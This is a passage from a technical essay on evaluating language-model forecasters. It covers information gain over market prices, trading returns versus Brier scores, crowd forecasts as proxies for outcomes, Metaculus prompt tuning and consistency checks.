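The second formula adds the term c × log odds of the forecast. Each fitted formula gives a probability to what happened, and the average logarithm of that probability is the formula's log-likelihood. The incremental log-likelihood is the second formula's log-likelihood minus the first's. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

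Unlike the edge, this measure doesn't reward a system for pushing every price away from 50% by the same factor, because the first formula already makes that correction. A system that did so only for political questions would still get some credit. The measure also doesn't penalize overconfidence, because the fit can shrink forecasts that are too extreme. The fit can also make c negative, which rewards a forecaster who is reliably wrong, so evaluators should report c too.

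Adding any variable to the formula, even random numbers, improves the fit by about 1/(2N) nats on average, where N is the number of questions. That is 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* subtracts this amount before comparing forecasters.

Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the corrected average gain for language models was about 0.001 nats. For the superforecasters in the July 2024 round, it was about 0.09 nats. If the price is 50%, a gain of 0.09 nats corresponds to knowing that the true chance is 71%, and a gain of 0.001 nats to knowing that it is 52%.

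The low figure for models applies to ForecastBench's own runs, which used simple prompts and at most supplied news articles, so it doesn't show that a system with good search adds nothing. Outside teams' systems, many of which use tools, averaged 0.004 nats, but this fell to nearly zero when the preprint left out their best round. Alur and colleagues' results are better evidence that search can help.

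The preprint also reports that models' contribution fell over time, to an average of −0.0024 nats for those released in 2026. A forecast can't contain negative information, so the figure must come from chance or from a correction that subtracts too much. The reasonable conclusion is that newer models, used this way, showed no sign of adding more.

This measure is also too noisy to rank individual systems. When the preprint split each round's questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. Pooling thousands of forecasts can show what a group of models contributes, but a developer with one system and a few hundred questions will usually learn more from mixing the system's forecasts with the market price.

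### What one human round can show

The preprint uses the superforecasters mainly to check that the measure can detect a contribution. One round is enough for that, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much more the superforecasters contribute than the models. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the difference was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The preprint's ratio of 75 to 1 isn't a useful summary, because the models' contribution is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would change the ratio greatly.

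The superforecasters may also have had a timing advantage. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on their questions, against 0.087 for their median. Dominus used almost the same questions but took the market price on the day forecasts were due, and found 0.100 for the market and 0.083 for the superforecasters. The preprint therefore appears to have used the older price from the question set, so the superforecasters would get credit for some news that had already reached the market by the due date. The models mostly couldn't read that news. With the newer price, the superforecasters' lead in Brier score shrinks by more than half.

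The 0.09 is also statistically uncertain because the correction of 1/(2N) is an approximation for large samples, and the 23 superforecasters in the average answered only about 28 market questions each. According to the preprint, the human figure could not be verified on held-out questions. The group's median forecast, with 56 questions, gives a similar corrected figure of 0.117, which is somewhat reassuring.

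Vaticinus Research, which published the preprint, discloses that its authors develop forecasting systems. They could benefit if readers believe that ordinary models add nothing to a market price. The data and code are public, so others can check the calculation. A new round of human forecasts would be more informative than a recalculation, especially since Wilson reports that Metaculus's Pros and the best bots were nearly level in summer 2026.

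### Do profits measure forecasting skill?

If a forecast contains information that the price lacks, trading on it should make money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi markets. Every model receives the same search results and the latest market prices, then gives a probability for each market. The evaluation covered 23 models and 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. It excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before resolution, when access to live news matters more than judgement.

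Prophet Arena then places an imaginary $1 bet on every market. It buys Yes if the model's probability divided by the market price is at least as high for Yes as for No, and otherwise it buys No. The return is the average payout per dollar, so a model breaks even at 1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
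| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but lost nearly 6 cents per dollar. Grok 4 ranked second among the five models on the Brier score and fourth on returns. All five lost money, although the abstract calls their returns "promising".

The market's own return of 0.899 is presumably what someone would have earned by buying Yes every time, so beating it is a weak test. When a forecaster repeats the market's probabilities, Yes and No have equal value, and the rule breaks the tie by buying Yes.

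Returns and Brier scores can disagree because the betting rule looks only at which side of the price a forecast is on. In the table below, the first forecaster is overconfident and has a worse expected Brier score than the market, yet makes a profit. The second has a much better Brier score than the market over two questions and still loses money. (The example ignores fees and spreads.)

| | Market price | True probability | Forecast | Expected edge | Expected payout from $1 |
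|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 70% | 90% | −0.03 | $1.17 |
| Second forecaster, question 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | +0.04 | $1.40 |
| Second forecaster, question 2 | 2% | 1% | 3% | −0.0003 | $0.50 |
| Second forecaster, average | | | | +0.02 | $0.95 |

The first forecaster buys Yes at 60 cents. A dollar buys 1.67 shares, which pay $1.17 on average because the event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% would have led to the same bet, so the return doesn't penalize the forecaster for being 20 points too high. The second forecaster makes a trivial mistake on a long shot, but the rule bets as much on it as on the question where the forecaster has a real advantage. Something similar may have happened to GPT-5, since a fixed $1 bet buys many shares when they are cheap.

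Profit also depends on the timing and size of bets, which is why Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to the real-money test in *Prediction Arena*. One model there won 71.4% of its settled bets, but that doesn't show skill either, because the same record would make money at an average price of 60 cents per share and lose money at 80 cents.

A trader with log utility bets more when her forecast is further from the price. If she forecasts p and the price is b, her wealth is multiplied by p/b if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is her log score minus the market's, so her long-run growth before fees measures her advantage over the market in log score.

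The overconfident forecaster in the table would eventually lose nearly all her money with these bets, even though the same forecasts earn 17 cents per dollar with fixed bets. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and a loss cuts it to a quarter. With a 70% chance of winning, her wealth shrinks by about 12% per bet in the long run.

Trading results show whether anyone can use a forecast to make money after fees and at the prices on offer, which scores don't show. They are weak evidence of accuracy unless the trader fixes the betting rule in advance and publishes every bet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting company FutureSearch "claims to be beating the stock market". A good return alone can't show how much of such a record comes from better probabilities and how much from risks that happened to pay off.

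### The Federal Reserve test

In the Financial Times test of July 2026, an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper used a backtest with controls to keep out later information and concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

A copy of the market price would also have tied, and the system relied on trackers including Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices. The test therefore can't show what the system would have contributed by itself. Running the system again with those sites blocked, as Alur and colleagues did, and then combining its forecasts with the market price would show whether the system adds anything.

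The superforecasters have a better record against the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier analysis by the Financial Times itself, which found them 30% more accurate than futures at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025.

Interest-rate decisions can't quickly show whether superforecasters add to the market price, because markets are usually close to certain by the meeting. Suppose the market gives the eventual decision a 92% chance and the superforecasters correctly say 97%. Their expected gain in Brier score is 0.0025 per meeting. That gain would reach two standard errors after about 190 meetings, which would take more than 23 years at eight scheduled meetings a year.

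Adding other central banks helps somewhat. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. The sample is still small, and central banks often respond to the same shocks, so 25 meetings provide less evidence than 25 independent questions would.

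## Can a crowd forecast replace an outcome that is not yet known?

Many questions take longer to resolve than an evaluator can wait. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, 33 were still open two years later. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the gold standard is to test a system on open questions and wait for the outcomes. A developer who wants to compare a hundred versions of a system this week can't wait that long, but crowd forecasts on the same questions are available immediately.

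Crowd forecasts are also less noisy than outcomes. Suppose each event has a 70% chance, system A correctly forecasts 70% and system B forecasts 60%. If the evaluator scores both systems by squared error against outcomes, A's expected lead is 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 independent questions to reach two standard errors. If the evaluator instead scores them against a crowd forecast that is right on average but typically misses by 10 points in either direction, the expected lead is the same but reaches two standard errors after about 16 questions. The number of questions needed is proportional to the variance of the value the systems are scored against, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for an outcome and 0.1² = 0.01 for this crowd.

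A crowd forecast can replace the outcome only if the crowd's errors cancel out. If the crowd's forecasts average 64% instead of 70%, they are closer to B's forecasts than to A's, and B wrongly ranks above A. Adding questions then makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

### A score that is highest for copying

Metaculus has adapted its baseline score for this purpose. Write c for the community prediction and p for the system's forecast. The adapted score treats c as the true probability and calculates what the system would earn on average:

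expected baseline score = c × 100(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c) × 100(1 + log₂(1 − p)).

Raising p increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the whole expression is proportional to

c/p − (1 − c)/(1 − p),

which is positive when p is below c, zero when p equals c and negative when p is above c. The score is therefore highest when the system repeats the community prediction.

Suppose the community prediction is 60% but the true probability is 80%.

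| Forecast | Expected score, treating the crowd's 60% as the truth | Expected score on actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +3 | +15 |
| 80% | −12 | +28 |

Under the adapted score, the system that forecasts the true probability does 15 points worse than one that copies the crowd's forecast, although it would do 13 points better if both were scored against outcomes.

### What a stand-in needs

Witkowski, Atanasov, Ungar and Krause studied this problem in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017). They call a number that takes the place of the outcome a proxy. Their main requirement is that the proxy be unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. For a squared-error score with true probability q and forecast p, the expected penalty is then

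(p − q)² + variance of the proxy.

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so the best forecast is still q. The formula also covers actual outcomes, which are unbiased proxies with a variance of q(1 − q). The researchers found that, on data from a large geopolitical tournament, proxy scores were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. That makes sense because adding questions reduces the effect of noise but not of bias.

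A crowd that is right on average can still produce a wrong ranking if some systems share its mistakes. Averaged over many questions,

squared distance from the crowd = system's squared error + crowd's squared error − 2 × average product of the two errors.

The last term improves a system's score when its errors go in the same direction as the crowd's. Suppose the crowd typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points. One system typically misses by 12 points, and its errors are independent of the crowd's, so its average squared distance from the crowd is 0.0144 + 0.01 = 0.0244. Another typically misses by 15 points, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the crowd's. Its average squared distance is 0.0225 + 0.01 − 0.018 = 0.0145, so the less accurate system appears much better. Systems that read the same news as the crowd will share some of its errors, and systems that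 have seen the crowd forecast will share more.

### Tuning prompts to the community prediction

Metaculus tried the adapted score. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) describes a program that searched for better prompts, the written instructions a language model receives with each question. The study used 342 open yes-or-no questions with more than 15 forecasters each, 112 for tuning and 230 for the final test.

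The program started from the prompt in Metaculus's own bots and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 alternatives. It ran each prompt on the 112 questions, with recent news from a search service, and calculated the expected baseline score. It then altered and combined the five best prompts to make 25 more, and repeated this until it had tried 100. The best few were then tested on the 230 test questions.

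christian and Wilson acknowledged that the score penalizes a bot for being better than the crowd. They used it because it gives quick feedback, and because a bot that maximized it "would be able to replace most forecasting platforms or prediction markets". That is a fair defence, since a cheap copy of the crowd's judgement would be valuable on the many questions that have no crowd.

The table gives the scores on the test questions, with 90% intervals. A copy of the community prediction would have scored 38.8.

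| Model | Original prompt | First tuned prompt | Second tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

Tuning clearly helped the weakest model, probably helped GPT-4.1 and didn't help DeepSeek-R1. The prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 also improved the scores of two other OpenAI models but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

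To check the method, Wilson scored three models whose ranking on real outcomes was known from an earlier tournament. The expected baseline score ranked them in the same order, with OpenAI's o1 first, DeepSeek-R1 second and GPT-4o third. This is mild support, because a random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six.

The gain for GPT-4.1 did not hold when the next live test scored forecasts against outcomes. Metaculus reports that in the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the tuned prompt averaged 2.8 points per question and the original averaged 4.7, over roughly 350 questions. These scores are on a different scale from those in the table, so only the order of the two prompts is comparable.

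The tuned prompt did better in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ranks 65 in-house bots against one another. GPT-4.1 with the tuned prompt came seventh with an average score of 6.84, just ahead of the standard version of the newer GPT-5.2. No GPT-4.1 bot with the original prompt appears in the top twelve, where the lowest score is 5.89. If Metaculus entered one, the tuned prompt beat it by about a point or more.

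The 95% interval for the tuned bot's spring average runs from 3.1 to 10.6. If the autumn scores were about as noisy, a two-point difference between two bots could easily be luck. The live results from the two seasons therefore don't show that tuning to the crowd made the bot worse, but they also give no good evidence that the 6.5-point gain was an improvement in forecasting.

Metaculus lists several untested explanations for the autumn result:

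- The community predictions may have been stale, so that the tuning penalized prompts for reacting to fresh news.
- The program may have found prompts that are good at guessing people's opinions, which isn't the same as forecasting events.
- The tuning questions may have differed too much from the tournament's. They were all yes-or-no questions, for example, while the tournament also had numeric and multiple-choice ones.
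- The tuning used a single forecast per question, whereas Metaculus's live bots normally combine five.

The test scores give some support to the last explanation. The original prompt's interval was wider than the tuned prompt's (±6.3 points against ±4.0), which suggests that it produced more wild forecasts. Averaging five forecasts removes much of this variation. Suppose random variation between runs adds 0.0225 to the original prompt's expected Brier score and 0.01 to the tuned prompt's. The tuned prompt's advantage from lower variation is then 0.0125 with one run, but only 0.0025 with an average of five.

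A survey of bot developers is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, those who evaluated their bots against the community prediction tended to score lower (correlation −0.32, p = 0.08), but a comparison of winners with non-winners showed no such pattern. Metaculus adds that the best bots now have little to learn from the community prediction because they have become competitive with it.

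### Unresolved questions on ForecastBench

In the original ForecastBench design, Karger and colleagues scored open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast and resolved ones against the outcome.

Squared-error scores against a crowd forecast and against the outcome differ greatly in size. Suppose a system forecasts 40%, and the crowd forecast is 42% a month later. While the question is open, the system's score is 0.02² = 0.0004. If the true chance is 42%, its expected score at resolution is 0.244, about 600 times higher. A system's average score would therefore get worse as its questions resolved, even if its forecasts had been as good as possible. For the same reason, average scores aren't comparable between systems with different shares of open questions.

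The rule also favoured entries that had seen the crowd forecast, because prices often move little in a few weeks. The ten best language-model entries on the first full leaderboard had all received the forecast. It would have helped them even if they had been scored only on outcomes, since crowd forecasts are informative, but the rule made their advantage look larger.

Slides that Karger and colleagues presented in 2025 still describe this rule, but ForecastBench appears to have dropped it since. The market score that Dominus reconstructed from the public code in August 2026 uses only resolved questions.

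Leaving out open questions can bias the evaluation. Questions with distant deadlines, like the earlier one about a minister's resignation, can resolve Yes early but usually cannot resolve No until the deadline, so early results favour forecasters who lean towards Yes. Counting each question only after its deadline avoids this bias but brings back the long wait.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

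Evaluators may never see an outcome for questions about the distant future or about what would have happened under a different policy. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed a method for such questions in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each forecaster's reward depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median.

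Forecasters who can't communicate but need to arrive at the same number can do so most naturally by each working out the right answer. When researchers tried the method on questions with known answers, forecasts were about as accurate as under ordinary scoring. In another study, two groups of superforecasters gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect Covid-19 deaths.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two groups with the same training and news sources can make the same mistake. The method also gives forecasters a reason to hold back unusual knowledge. Someone who believes the chance is 80%, but expects the other group's median to be 60%, gets the largest reward by reporting 60%. The reward also doesn't correct a shared convention, because if everyone expects the others to say 50%, each person does best by saying 50% too.

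These problems would be worse for language models. Two copies of one model would agree closely without any effort to find the truth, and models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits people better than it suits an automatic benchmark.

A related design replaces the other group with one person who later studies the question more carefully. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted what an evaluator would believe about a claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. Their pay depended on how much closer they came to the evaluator's view than the combined forecast did. A forecaster with better information can therefore earn more by using it than by copying the group, provided the evaluator is likely to find the same information. But forecasters can also earn more by correctly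 guessing the evaluator's biases.

### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

Forecasts can also be checked for consistency with each other, which requires neither a crowd nor an outcome. If a system gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% too, at least one forecast is wrong, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with ten kinds of consistency check.

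They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could make from it with no risk. The calculation treats the system's forecasts as the prices of an automated market maker that rewards a trader according to the change in log score. In the election example, the trader moves both prices from 60% to 50%. On the party that wins, she loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182. On the party that loses, its chance of losing has gone from 40% to 50%, so she gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. Her sure profit is 0.041, whichever party wins. (The example ignores other parties.)

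For any forecast a on an event and forecast b on its opposite, the largest sure profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. A threshold is needed because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

Other checks cover more complicated relations. A system that gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, and a 40% chance of being struck down in court if it passes, should give a 20% chance that both happen. Language models wrote the related questions, and other model calls removed sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

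The researchers tested whether consistency indicates accuracy by comparing violations with Brier scores for various models and prompts from 2024. They used 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, plus 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Check, measured by sure profit | Platform questions | News questions |
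|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the court example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it was one of ten checks. The check on opposites is unreliable because a forecaster can pass it by answering 50% to every question.

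Part of the correlation exists because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, and the combined measure correlates only slightly more strongly. With about 14 forecasters, some of which use the same model, the true value behind a correlation of 0.62 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The study also didn't test any of today's models.

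Consistency is a poor target for improving a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the checks they targeted, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. An evaluator should therefore keep some checks secret so that developers can't tune their forecasters to pass them.

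Unlike scoring against a crowd, consistency checks don't penalize a system for being better than the crowd. The researchers also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. Developers can use them now to find faults in long-range forecasts, and once the outcomes are known, they can test whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate.

### Training on prices or on outcomes

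The choice between crowd forecasts and outcomes also arises in training. A model trained on market prices, as Levy's was, will also learn the market's biases. If political prices are too close to 50%, the model's political forecasts will be as well.

Outcomes are noisier than prices on each question, but the noise averages out over thousands of questions and the bias in prices doesn't. Recent results suggest that training on outcomes works. Metaculus reports that Foresight-32B, which was trained on resolved questions, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B, which was only prompted. The developer Mantic raised an open model's baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 with similar training. Both results come from backtests, so leakage may have improved the scores, but they weaken the argument that a model can't learn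 well from single yes-or-no outcomes.

Prices may still be useful early in training, when a model makes large errors and even a biased crowd can correct them. Outcomes should replace prices as the model approaches the crowd's accuracy.

### When is the substitution safe?

A crowd forecast can replace outcomes when the systems being evaluated are much less accurate than the crowd and differ a lot from one another. Suppose the crowd typically misses the true probability by 5 percentage points. The table compares pairs of systems. In each pair, the worse system's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the crowd's errors, and the better system's errors are uncorrelated with them.

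| Typical errors of the two systems | Better system's squared distance from the crowd | Worse system's squared distance from the crowd | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 points | 0.0250 | 0.0325 | correct |
| 6 and 7 points | 0.0061 | 0.0039 | reversed |

The first pair resembles an early stage of development, where a developer wants to discard bad prompts or find a bug. GPT-4.1-nano's original prompt was one such bad prompt, and did worse than forecasting 50% on everything. The second pair resembles a contest between leading systems, where scoring against the crowd is likely to favour whichever is more conventional. Scoring against the crowd cannot support a claim that a system is better than the crowd, because the crowd's own forecast always gets the best possible score.

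The crowd forecast should be recent and come from more than a handful of people, and the systems being evaluated should not have seen it. Political market prices are a bad choice without recalibration. If a price of 70 cents corresponds to a true probability of about 83%, a system that correctly forecasts 83% will score worse against that price than one that forecasts 75%.

A later price is a better stand-in for the outcome than the current price, because scoring against it doesn't automatically reward copying the current price. It is also less noisy than the outcome. In the earlier example, where a calibrated 60% price moves to 95% or 25% within three weeks, the later price has a variance of 0.1225, compared with 0.24 for the outcome. An evaluator therefore needs about half as many questions and waits only three weeks.

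Before relying on a crowd forecast, an evaluator can test it on questions that have already resolved, by ranking the same saved forecasts once against the crowd and once against the outcomes. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the crowd forecast isn't a safe replacement for outcomes when evaluating systems of that quality. This test isn't possible yet for questions that resolve decades from now, and success on short-term questions is weak evidence that the crowd is reliable so far ahead. Evaluators should label a score against the crowd on those long-term questions "agreement with the crowd", not "accuracy".
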